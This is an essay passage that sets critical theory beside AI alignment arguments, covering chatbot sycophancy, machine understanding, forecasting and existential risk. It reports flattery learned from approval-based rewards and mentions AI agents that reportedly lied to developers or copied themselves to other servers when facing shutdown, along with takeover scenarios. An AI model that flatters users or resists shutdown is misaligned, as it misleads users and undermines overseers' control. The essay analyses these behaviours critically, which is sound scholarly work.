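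The comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery because Cheng and colleagues had instructed the other version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Part of the difference may come from that instruction, since few people would want to return to a chatbot that condemned them. Participants also only stated their intentions, after a single conversation. Still, they approved of the replies that made them less willing to make amends, so their approval was a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

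Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which has a very large audience. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

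### A failure or a product that works?

Alignment researchers treat sycophancy as a failure of training, as does *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a conference paper cited in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026). Developers want a chatbot that helps people, but they can't measure help directly, so they reward approval instead. Users give approval at once, while the consequences of bad advice come later and also affect other people. The system then learns to earn approval. Rewarding approval in place of help is the same kind of mistake that produced the agent with a bucket over its head.

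A critic in Adorno's tradition could dispute that the chatbot's flattery was a failure, since OpenAI wanted users to like the replies and they did. Cheng and colleagues observe that developers have little reason to reduce flattery, because it encourages people to keep using the product. On this view, the flattering chatbot works as intended, as does a hit song that lets listeners congratulate themselves on guessing the tune.

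The withdrawal is awkward for the simplest form of this reading, because OpenAI gave up a version that its users had liked, and its own written rules already discouraged flattery. Adorno and Horkheimer's answer to such cases was that a loss for one firm can be a legitimate expense for the system as a whole. But if both the release and the withdrawal confirm the theory, neither tests it. A better test would be whether companies limit flattery for years even when they lose users by doing so, but outsiders can't easily find that out.

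The two accounts also agree on more than their language suggests. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that studio heads only appear to be in command, because society forces the industry's methods on them. Their theory therefore allows for a chatbot trait that no manager ordered, as long as the market explains it. An alignment researcher would expect the same trait in a chatbot from a charity or a state laboratory, if its developers rewarded approval in the same way. I think the alignment researcher has the stronger argument here, because the mathematics of RLHF contains raters and rewards but no profits. Profit does explain why a company might add the thumbs-up button to the reward and be slow to take it out.

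OpenAI and Adorno would also propose different remedies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users personalise ChatGPT further. Adorno would have rejected satisfaction as the standard, even over the long term, because he thought the culture industry had formed the tastes it satisfied. He believed that anyone who studied how a piece of music was made could judge it right or wrong, whatever listeners felt. Few people would trust an expert to judge advice about their marriage that way, so it is as hard for Adorno's heirs as for OpenAI to say who should set a chatbot's standards.

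### Where the comparison is weaker

Adorno and Horkheimer contrasted the telephone, which lets people speak, with the radio, which turns everyone into a listener who cannot reply. A chatbot is more like the telephone. Users can reject an answer, argue with it or ask for something stranger, and this works. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee and got the same joke each time. When they asked for five jokes with the probability of each, they got five different ones. In creative writing, such requests raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the original model's variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

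So tuning hides the unusual replies without destroying them. But most people will never ask a chatbot for a probability distribution, and Jiang and colleagues object that such methods leave the work to users. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* reports that tuning can also make models harder to steer by instructions in the prompt. Being able to answer back doesn't protect users from flattery either. Participants in the live experiment could take the conversation wherever they liked, and the flattering version still affected them.

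Walter Benjamin's more hopeful view of mechanical reproduction raises a different objection. As Bruschi and Medeiros recount, he valued photography and film for revealing what he called the optical unconscious, the things people had always lived among and never noticed, such as a gesture in slow motion. He also mocked critics for spending nearly a century asking whether photography was art when they should have asked how it was changing art. The same mockery could apply to Konicz, who dismisses "AI art" as ridiculous. His own essay contains evidence for Benjamin's view, since it describes independent designers who use AI to give their games artwork and spoken dialogue that they could hardly have afforded before.

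That is a real gain, because more people can make things. A counterpart to Benjamin's optical unconscious is harder to find. A camera records whatever is in front of it, including what nobody expected, whereas a model that raters have steered towards typical outputs is poorly suited to noticing the unexpected. Benjamin thought the danger of photography lay in its commercial use, and Bruschi and Medeiros take a similar view of AI.

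The objection that has gained the most force since 2022 is that developers no longer train chatbots only on human approval. They also train them on problems whose answers a program can check, so a wrong answer earns no reward even if people like it. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and agreement with its written principles among its rewards, alongside whether users like the reply. An assistant that learns mostly from proofs and working code would have little in common with a product of the culture industry such as a hit song.

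Much of what people ask for has no such check, however. Jiang and colleagues sorted user requests and found that 26,070 allowed many good answers and 8,817 did not. Creative writing was the largest category among the open-ended requests. The requests were short, in English and made to an older model, so the balance may be different now that people use AI for long programming tasks. But the culture industry thesis is about stories, advice and consolation, and developers still need someone's judgement to assess those.

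Written principles can provide some restraint on chatbots trained on human approval. Hollywood had written principles too, in the Hays Office's censorship code, but Adorno and Horkheimer thought the code merely confirmed the studios' habit of tempting audiences with what they would never show. A rule against flattery is more promising because it forbids something that users reward. But it restrains a chatbot only as far as developers give it weight in training, and in April 2025 OpenAI gave its rule too little.

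## Does it matter whether the machine really thinks?

A chatbot that has learned what people like to read could give advice that sounds wise without understanding it. Many critics believe that no AI system understands what it writes. They treat this as a reason to ignore superintelligence, since there seems little point in worrying that machines will become too intelligent if they aren't intelligent at all.

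The argument about superintelligence concerns what a system can bring about. Even if the critics are right that machines don't think, they need to name something a machine will be unable to do because it doesn't think. The clearest predictions of this kind have mostly been wrong.

### Parrots and an octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it reads. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker might use it to communicate. Understanding e means working out i. Bender and Koller conclude that the model cannot learn how the two are related because it sees a vast number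 of expressions but never what anyone meant by them.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, studies the patterns for a long time, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in reply to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected the word "stick" with a stick and cannot help. Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

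A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its famous name. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) The paper described a language model as a system that uses probabilities to stitch together pieces of language it has seen, "but without any reference to meaning". The results look coherent because readers are used to imagining a speaker's beliefs and intentions, and they do it even when there is no speaker.

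There was evidence for this at the time. Google's model BERT had scored surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated, because it had been relying on the presence of certain words.

The parrot paper has about 8,000 citations, according to Transformer, but many people who repeat its slogan overlook the limits of the argument behind it. Bender and Koller discuss systems trained only to predict text, and expressly exclude those that learn from anything more, such as photographs paired with text or examples labelled to show which statements follow from others. Developers also train today's chatbots on images, human ratings and problems with checkable answers, so the octopus argument no longer applies to them directly.

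The argument has a gap even for models trained only on text. Bender and Koller say that an octopus that doesn't know what the words mean would have to memorise infinitely many replies, but it could learn rules instead. There are infinitely many sums, yet a child who has learned to carry can do ones she has never seen.

### Only living things think

Some German philosophers deny that machines think because of the nature of mind, rather than because of the training data. In *Kritik der Digitalisierung*, which he presents as a critical theory of digitalisation, Feige (2025) argues that only living beings have mental capacities. In his view, a thinking being must not only produce sensible sentences but also use them to refer to things and events in the world. He follows Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that to act is to see something as good and bring it about. A robot whose sensors compare a room's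 temperature with a target doesn't act in this sense. Feige adds that an agent must have a form of life, as a wolf or a human being does. He cautiously concludes that the lack of life could be an insurmountable obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI) under current approaches.

In his February 2026 lecture *KI und das Leben des Geistes*, Feige drew on the view that reason is the way people have all their capacities, including perception, rather than an extra capacity on top of those they share with animals. If so, engineers can't build reason without the animal capacities. He also described the question of whether AI has even rudimentary mental capacities as an extension of a "disruptive agenda" into philosophy, which may explain why the question is fashionable but doesn't answer it.

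Anton Friedrich Koch, a philosopher who combines Hegel with analytic philosophy, goes further and calls strong AI (autonomous, human-like AI) "logically impossible". Schubert (2025), in *Intelligenz im Zeitalter ihrer technischen Reproduzierbarkeit*, sets out Koch's reasoning, which is roughly as follows.

1. Thinking about things depends on experiencing their qualities, such as the redness of a tomato.
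2. Only something with a body of some kind can have such experiences.
3. AI deals only in representations of things, never in the things themselves.
4. Therefore AI cannot think, and whatever intelligence it shows is "parasitic on human intelligence".

Schubert finds two mistakes in Koch's argument. Koch infers that strong AI is impossible from the fact that nobody can even guess how to build it, which shows only that people don't know how. He also assumes his conclusion by defining AI from the start as something that only represents. Both objections are good, but Schubert's counterexample is weaker. He mentions Neuralink, Elon Musk's project to connect brains to computers, but there the brain would supply the experience. Schubert concedes later in the article that a success of this kind would only confirm that strong AI needs a living body.

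### Schubert's reply: Descartes, Horkheimer and Hegel

In his 2026 essay on critical theory's silence about AI, Schubert argues that nearly all these critics repeat René Descartes's view that only human beings have a will and an intellect, and that animals are automata which follow their rules blindly. Descartes could imagine a machine that spoke, and even one that cried out in pain when touched. But he thought people could still tell it from a human being, because it could never respond sensibly to everything said to it, as even the dullest person can, and because it would fail at some tasks even if it did others better than people. In his view, reason is an all-purpose instrument, while a machine needs a special mechanism for every task. Schubert says that today's critics have replaced "will" with "intentionality" and "rules" with "algorithm" and otherwise changed little.

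This is unfair to several of them. Descartes separated the mind from the body, but Feige and Koch tie them together. Bender and Koller argue that children learn words by attending to things together with other people, which is closer to Hegel, whom Schubert himself favours, than to Descartes. They mention Dutch children who watch German television and don't learn German.

Schubert also criticises Horkheimer, whose attack on instrumental reason seems to offer critical theorists a ready-made account of AI. Horkheimer compared modern reason to a machine that has thrown off its pilot and races blindly into space. He wrote that reason has become irrational and stupid at the moment of its perfection. On this account, AI might be instrumental reason perfected.

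Schubert calls Horkheimer's attack undialectical, meaning that it considers only one side of a contradictory development. Horkheimer hardly mentioned what technical reasoning had done for medicine, knowledge or freedom. He also chose the wrong opponent in the American philosopher John Dewey, who treated hope, anxiety and imagination as central to thought. The charge is mostly fair, though in his earlier article Schubert quotes a passage in which Horkheimer allows that technical progress might lead to a more humane age.

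Schubert finds a better starting point in Hegel, who distinguished the understanding, which works with fixed concepts and sharp oppositions, from reason. But Schubert stresses that, for Hegel, reason is the same understanding once it reflects on how it works. Calculation is therefore part of the life of the mind, and even a machine is a product of the mind.

Hegel's account of habit also offers a reply to the complaint that AI merely repeats patterns from its training. He wrote that people tend to speak of habit with contempt, although it is present at every level of mental activity, including the freest thinking. A fluent reader, for example, no longer notices the letters. Education involves more than drill, because children also learn the norms other people live by through dealing with them. Hegel thought that even self-consciousness develops only through recognition by others. If intelligence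 develops in this way, nobody has it simply by nature, and it is less obvious that an artificial system could not acquire it.

Schubert regards AI as a system of interaction that includes both people and machines, rather than as a property of a computer, so he thinks it already meets part of the social condition. He also points to robots with increasingly good sensors, and to reports that AI agents have lied to their developers or copied themselves to other servers when facing shutdown.

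The social part of this reply is the weakest, because a library and its readers also form a social system, yet the library doesn't think. In 2025 Schubert still held that AI lacked the experience of pain, desire and death from which intentions arise, though he added "as of today". His arguments show that the critics haven't ruled out artificial thought, but not that any machine thinks.

For a fuller theory he turns to Reza Negarestani, an Iranian-born philosopher whose book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) connects Hegel with AI. Negarestani thinks that sceptics and enthusiasts about AGI both treat the present human mind as a fixed standard. The sceptics assume that nobody can reproduce human biology or experience artificially, while the enthusiasts assume that enough statistical inference and problem-solving, or a copy of the brain, will produce AGI. Negarestani thinks that people's idea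 of what a mind is should remain open to revision, and that trying to conceive of AGI is one way to revise it.

Schubert compares this to Walter Benjamin's account of how photography and film destroyed the "aura" of the unique artwork and changed what people meant by art. He suspects that many of AI's critics are defending the aura of human thought. Negarestani's point also counts against anyone who believes that intelligence is only problem-solving, but Bostrom's argument requires only that a system good enough at solving problems could be dangerous.

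### A banal takeover

Schubert considers it "nicht unwahrscheinlich" (not unlikely) that AI could take power. He laughs at the idea of a server in an underground bunker seeking world domination like a James Bond villain, and expects something more banal. If people acquire intelligence through habit and education, they can lose it through lack of practice. AI gives them ready-made knowledge that looks like objective fact, so they may wonder why they should doubt it or learn a foreign language. Kant's motto for the Enlightenment, to have the courage to use one's own understanding, would gradually lose its force.

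In the earlier article he suggests that such a system would gain power by integrating people, not by dominating them. Feige shares part of this fear, though the two disagree about machine minds. In his lecture, Feige's first objection to widespread AI is that people damage their ability to deliberate when they skip the process of understanding and go straight to the product.

This is a plausible danger, although neither philosopher measures how much ability people are losing. It is also compatible with the danger that alignment researchers describe, and would make it worse, because people who can no longer check a system's work are easier to deceive. A less banal takeover wouldn't require a bunker, and Schubert's own examples of agents that resist shutdown are evidence for it.

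### What a denial has to predict

Bostrom's definition of intelligence covers only prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a machine can meet it without feeling or understanding anything. A chess program, for example, can win without enjoying it. The German philosopher Markus Gabriel takes a similar position. According to the blurb of one of his books, machines solve many problems better than people do but cannot think, because thinking depends on biology. A superintelligence that couldn't think in Gabriel's sense would be no less capable.

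A machine's lack of understanding could even make it more dangerous. An essay from the publisher Urbanomic traces Bostrom's orthogonality thesis back to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who compared machines to magic that grants people what they ask for rather than what they intend. His example was Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to do his chores and cannot stop it from flooding the house. The apprentice would have been safer if the broom had understood him. Today's chatbots are much better at working out what people mean.

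So anyone who wants to dismiss superintelligence on these grounds needs a further premise, that a system without understanding cannot do something the danger requires. Feige could say that such a system cannot have goals, because it sees nothing as good. This is the most promising candidate, because the argument for the risk does rely on goals, though only in a thin sense. An AI system that keeps steering towards one outcome, and finds another route whenever its operators block the first, is just as hard to stop if they decide not to call that outcome its goal.

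Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing whom Feige quotes, comes closer to a testable claim. He holds that existing AI systems don't know the difference between their internal states and the world those states represent. If he is right, one might expect them to be bad at noticing their own mistakes.

### Proofs and ciphers

Descartes' tests are the easiest to apply. Chatbots pass the first because they now answer sensibly on almost any subject. The second is harder to settle, but a single model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems without a special mechanism for each.

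In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day. Claude had no existing proof to copy, and a haphazard string of familiar phrases would not have passed the checker. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

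A defender of the octopus argument can reasonably reply that a formal proof is itself a matter of form, because the checker applies rules to symbols without using any knowledge of prime numbers. But then a system can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics without understanding what the symbols mean. Bender and Koller anticipated something similar when they wrote that if models trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate accurately, that would show accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Repeatedly revising the theory this way protects the claim that machines don't understand, but only by giving up the predictions the theory was supposed to make.

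A codebreaker faces a problem like the octopus's, starting with strings of symbols without knowing what they are about. In autumn 2026, people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* describes how the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. These solutions don't prove understanding either, because human codebreakers also rely on patterns such as the most common letters, but they do show that AI succeeded where people had long failed.

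Cantwell Smith's claim has also become a weaker basis for predicting that AI will fail. An AI agent that works on a piece of software for a day has to run the program, notice when it doesn't work and change it. The agent can correct its mistakes by checking the results, whether or not it knows the difference between its own states and the world.

Chatbots still sometimes make up an answer when they don't know one, as one would expect of a speaker with no regard for truth.

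All these achievements involve text, symbols or software, so we can infer little from them about how well a machine would do with some sticks and a real bear. They also can't refute Feige's suggestion about AGI, because he doesn't name a task at which a lifeless system must fail.

### Meaning, responsibility and moral standing

Whether machines understand still matters for other reasons. When a doctor tells a patient that a lump is harmless, the doctor means it and vouches for it. A chatbot may produce the same sentence, and the sentence may be true. But if Bender and Koller are right, nobody has told the patient anything, and the patient needs some other reason to rely on the sentence.

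A related problem is who is responsible for what a machine writes. Bender, Gebru and colleagues observe that people read a text as the work of someone who is accountable for it. They suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output. Suppose a company publishes a proof by its model and has to withdraw it because of a sign error. The company has to answer for the model's mistake. If Feige is right that AI cannot act, putting the model's name on the paper wouldn't relieve anyone at the company of responsibility.

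Moral standing depends most directly on consciousness. Developers do AI systems no wrong by retraining them or switching them off if the systems feel nothing. But if the systems can suffer, developers owe them some consideration, and people might wrong even a perfectly safe system.

The answer also affects how bad it would be to lose control. If Koch is right, machines that replaced humanity would have no experiences, and nothing could go well or badly for them. His view doesn't make a takeover any less likely, but it removes the comfort someone might find in thinking the machines would be worthy successors with good lives of their own.

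## Why do critical theorists distrust predictions about technology?

The argument about superintelligence concerns a machine nobody has built yet, and many critical theorists distrust anyone who claims to know what technology will do. This distrust is much older than AI, and Marxists learned some of it when their own predictions failed. Their distrust is a good reason to doubt people who put a date on superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to ignore a warning about what could happen if companies build AI systems in a certain way.

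### Recipes, currents and forbidden images

Marx refused to describe a communist society in any detail. When a Paris journal reproached him for merely analysing the facts, he replied, in the 1873 afterword to *Capital*, that he did not write recipes for the cookshops of the future. Earlier socialists had drawn up detailed plans. Charles Fourier, for example, had specified the buildings and daily timetable of his ideal communities. Marx expected workers to find out during their own struggle what institutions they needed.

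But Marx did make predictions. He wrote in the same book that capitalism brings about its own negation with the inexorability of a law of nature. Many German Social Democrats took comfort from this, but people who expect to win anyway have less reason to fight. In his 1940 theses on the concept of history, Walter Benjamin wrote that nothing had corrupted German workers so much as the belief that they were moving with a current driven by technical progress.

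In a 1933 essay on prediction in the social sciences, Horkheimer argued that sociologists' ability to predict depends on the society they study as well as on their methods. In an economy that nobody directs, the combined results of people's actions take everyone by surprise. If people planned their common life together, a sociologist could predict much of it from their decisions. So a sociologist who wants exact predictions ought to want a more rational society.

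By 1937 Horkheimer had also come to treat the theorist as part of the society being studied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critical theory reflects on the circumstances it came from and tries to change them. A theorist who predicts that a strike will fail may discourage the strikers, whether or not she means to, while an astronomer who predicts an eclipse has no effect on the moon.

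Adorno took Marx's refusal further. In *Negative Dialectics* (1966) he compared it to the biblical ban on images of God, and argued that a materialist should not depict utopia. People whose society has formed their wishes would probably imagine more of what they already have. In *Minima Moralia* he committed to little more than the demand that nobody should go hungry.

Adorno's ban applies to pictures of the good society. It counts against technologists who promise that AI will bring endless abundance, but Adorno never thought it stopped him from describing disasters.

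### Mill owners and steam boilers

Herbert Marcuse rejected technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society must follow. A machine can be neutral in the sense that people can use it for different purposes, but he insisted that it always belongs to a particular society. Delanty and Harris argue that his real target was technocracy, the use of technical reasoning to dominate people, and that he opposed any revolt against industry as such. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he feared that technical reasoning had spread so far that people could no longer conceive of a different society. Such people would take a prediction about machines as a prediction about society as a whole.

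Andrew Feenberg, who studied with Marcuse, analyzed determinism more carefully in a 1992 essay. He identified two claims in it, that technology advances along a single track and that society has to adapt to each stage as it arrives.

He cited the history of the bicycle against the idea that technology develops along a single track. The model with a huge front wheel was once a rival of the modern type, built for young men who wanted to race, while the modern type was for people who wanted to arrive safely. The big-wheeled model looks like a primitive ancestor only in hindsight.

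Feenberg disputed the claim that society must adapt to technology by recalling the British factory owners of the 1840s, who warned that limiting the hours of women and children would ruin industry. Parliament imposed the limit, and the factories adapted. In the United States, exploding steamboat boilers killed thousands of people before Congress imposed effective safety rules in 1852. Afterwards people thought of the safer design as simply what a boiler was, rather than as a compromise between engineering and politics.

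A company director who says that competition leaves no choice but to build ever more capable AI is in much the same position as the mill owners. But the history of boilers also supports the people who warn about AI. The warnings about explosions were true, and Congress took decades to act on them. Congress could learn from accidents because each one left most of the country alive and in control of its boilers, but it could not learn this way from a permanent loss of control over AI.

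### The man who named futurology

Ossip Flechtheim (1909–1998), who coined the word "futurology", had briefly worked among the critical theorists. He was a left-wing lawyer and political scientist from a Jewish family in Germany. The Nazis forced him out of the legal service, and in 1939 he reached the United States, where he worked at Horkheimer's exiled Institute in New York. In 1940 he moved to Atlanta University, a Black university in the South, where he came up with the word in about 1943. In a 1945 article, "Teaching the Future", he urged colleges to offer courses on the subject.

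His connection with the Institute was therefore slight. He never belonged to Horkheimer's inner circle, and he had left the Institute by the time he named futurology, so it would be wrong to call the field a product of the Frankfurt School.

Flechtheim came to dislike much of what others called futurology. He thought forecasters in Cold War think tanks mostly extended the existing order into the future. He subtitled his 1970 book "the struggle for the future", and in later work he described three possible outcomes: the destruction of humanity, a new kind of Caesarism, and a world society based on solidarity. He didn't say which would happen, because he thought that depended on what people did. His example suggests that a critic of capitalism can study the future without treating it as settled.

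### Why forecasts can do harm

A forecast about society can help bring about what it describes. In the sociologist Robert Merton's classic example from 1948, depositors hear that a sound bank is going to fail, so they all withdraw their money and it fails. Suppose a minister hears that a rival country will have superintelligence by 2028. She doubts it but funds a crash programme to be safe. Her rivals notice and speed up too, and the date becomes more plausible because people acted on the forecast.

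Predictions about AI might also fulfil themselves through training data, a route Merton could not have foreseen. The alignment researcher Alex Turner suggested in 2025 that models trained on many stories about treacherous AI might learn to behave like the AI in them. If he is right, even a careful warning could do some damage once it enters the training data. Developers could filter such texts out, so this risk is a better reason to choose training data carefully than to stop publishing warnings.

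Critical theorists also distrust predictions that present a change as inevitable, because these hide the decisions that would bring it about. "AI will replace half of all clerks" leaves out the managers who would dismiss the clerks and the governments that could tax or forbid the replacement. This is a form of reification, since it treats the result of future human decisions as a natural event, like weather. People who think of the outcome this way discuss how to prepare for it and stop asking whether they want it.

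Finally, distant harms can take attention from present ones. Thelot (2026) complains in *The AI Apocalypse* that "the promise of digital heaven obscures the realities of terrestrial hell", such as face recognition that misidentifies Black people and hiring software that excludes disabled applicants. In the best test of this claim so far, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found evidence against it. In their survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, those who read about existential risk worried more about it, but no less about AI's immediate harms. But the experiments measured only what readers thought, and the two concerns may still compete for scarcer resources such as money, research posts and parliamentary time.

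Thelot mainly argues that warnings about AI repeat an old religious story. In this story, a corrupt world receives a prophecy and goes through tribulation and mortal danger, then a higher power saves it and utopia begins. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world, and infers that the warnings matter more as an expression of ancient anxieties than they do for policy.

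The resemblance to religious prophecy is real in some authors, but it can't settle whether they are right, since a flood forecast also has a prophet, a tribulation and a few people who prepare. The list of failed predictions of doom is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. And many who fear superintelligence want people not to build it, and do not regard the catastrophe as a stage on the way to paradise.

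### Small probabilities and enormous futures

Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Calamity Theory*, raise a more serious objection to the reasoning in existential-risk studies, the field that examines threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. They argue that people in the field have come to equate being rational with quantifying risks, using the kind of probability theory that insurers use.

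In a 2013 example, Bostrom assumed that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save an average of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million. By this calculation, a change too small for anyone to detect outweighs a disaster that kills a million people today.

In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods describe the difference between "unlikely" and "impossible" as a fundamental feature of thinking about existential risk that nobody has theorised properly. An impossible scenario has an expected loss of zero, but a very unlikely one has an enormous expected loss if the future at stake is large enough. When the estimated probability is one in a hundred million, no evidence could show a researcher whether the scenario is very unlikely or impossible.

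Researchers in the field admit part of this. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* describes estimates of that likelihood as speculative and reliant on new and creative methods. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the dominant approach defines existential risk as the loss of very large quantities of value. Its idea of value is utilitarian and also transhumanist, in that it favours using technology to move beyond the human condition. They consider the approach undemocratic because most people don't share those values.

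Schuster and Woods also compare existential-risk theory with the work of the philosopher Ray Brassier, who argues that the eventual death of all the stars already cancels the meaning people find in life. Existential-risk theorists want to prevent extinction and Brassier thinks it is certain, but both judge what matters now by a remote end. Schuster and Woods would rather separate planning how people can care for one another, as in a pandemic, from speculating about the end of the universe. They half-seriously suggest that political theories cover arbitrary, medium-length periods, such as 100,000 years.

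These are good objections to Bostrom's calculation. They have less force against the fear of misaligned AI, which doesn't need such a calculation. Carlsmith's rough estimate of the risk is 5 per cent by 2070. If the catastrophe killed everyone in a population of eight billion, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million people, without counting anyone born later. Someone could believe that Carlsmith's figure is ten times too high and still think the danger urgent. The figure is a guess, but a dispute over whether the risk is 5 or 0.5 per cent is an ordinary one about evidence.

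Schuster and Woods are weaker on the paperclip story, which they call a "capitalist fever dream". They ask who would program a machine to make endless paperclips. Nobody would, but that is no objection to the story, which is about a system that does something nobody wanted.

### A date, a condition and a plan

Much of the disagreement comes from treating every statement about the future as a prediction of what will happen. "Superintelligence will arrive by 2027" is a forecast with a date, but "If companies train such systems in this way, people may lose control of them" is a conditional claim, which can be true even if nobody ever builds the systems. Similarly, a government can draw up emergency powers to shut down a data centre while thinking the emergency unlikely.

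Karl Popper, who opposed the Frankfurt School in a dispute about method in German sociology, made a similar distinction between predicting that a typhoon is coming and stating that a shelter needs a certain kind of buttress to withstand one. He also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because anyone who fully foresaw a discovery would already have made it. The arrival of superintelligence may depend on such discoveries, which is one more reason to distrust predictions of when it will arrive.

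Critical theory's objections apply most strongly to forecasts that give a date. Such forecasts can start a race to build the technology, they ignore the people who could choose a different course, and their record in AI is poor. In 1965, for example, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

A conditional claim is better because it states the decision in its "if" clause. It can still mislead, because people who repeat it often drop the condition, and whoever formulates it chooses which conditions to mention. Alignment researchers, for example, usually vary the training method but assume that the company's ownership stays the same. A critical theorist could fairly ask them to consider also what would happen if a public body trained the system, or if the staff could veto its release.

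Plans for a possibility have a different weakness: they can make a danger seem acceptable. A government that hands out leaflets on surviving a nuclear war may make the war easier to contemplate. But refusing to plan has drawbacks too. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes that analysts invent and refine scenarios of catastrophe, then estimate how likely and how damaging each would be, as an underwriter does, without predicting which one will occur. Schuster and Woods would probably dislike the underwriting, but the procedure at least makes analysts look for dangers that nobody has lived through.

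Among those who warn about AI, people who call for slowing or stopping its development most clearly deny that it is inevitable. The title of Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a possible date for recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz thinks this would probably end very badly, but also writes, "We could stop the labs." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. One can doubt their motives or their forecasts, but people don't ask for a brake on something they believe is unstoppable. Benjamin used the same image in his notes for the theses, where he wondered whether revolutions were the passengers reaching for the emergency brake rather than the locomotives of history, as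 Marx had called them.

### The sceptics' own forecasts

Critics of AI make predictions too. The n+1 writers forecast a stall, although their 2025 essay, in an extract published as beSpacific's *Large Language Muddle*, acknowledged a "boom in sophistication" over the previous few years. In September 2025, EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* suggested more cautiously that language models might be nearing their limits. Pasquinelli's remarks about model collapse were a similar forecast.

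These forecasts had some basis. Willison (2024), summarising an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, noted that no laboratory had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. A year earlier, more data and bigger models had seemed to be the key to progress. By December 2024, the dominant story was that this method no longer worked and that models would improve by computing for longer before they answered. A sceptic could cite that reversal as evidence against confident stories about technology, but it is equally evidence against the confident story that progress was over.

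Progress has since become faster, at least at one leading company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

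The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research explained perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

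News reports left out some of this caution. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but didn't mention well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. Progress on such tasks need not mean equal progress in judgement or in advice about a marriage.

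The public also has to take much of the assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Mowshowitz reports that they included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress again, which a sceptical reader would want to check. However, METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it.

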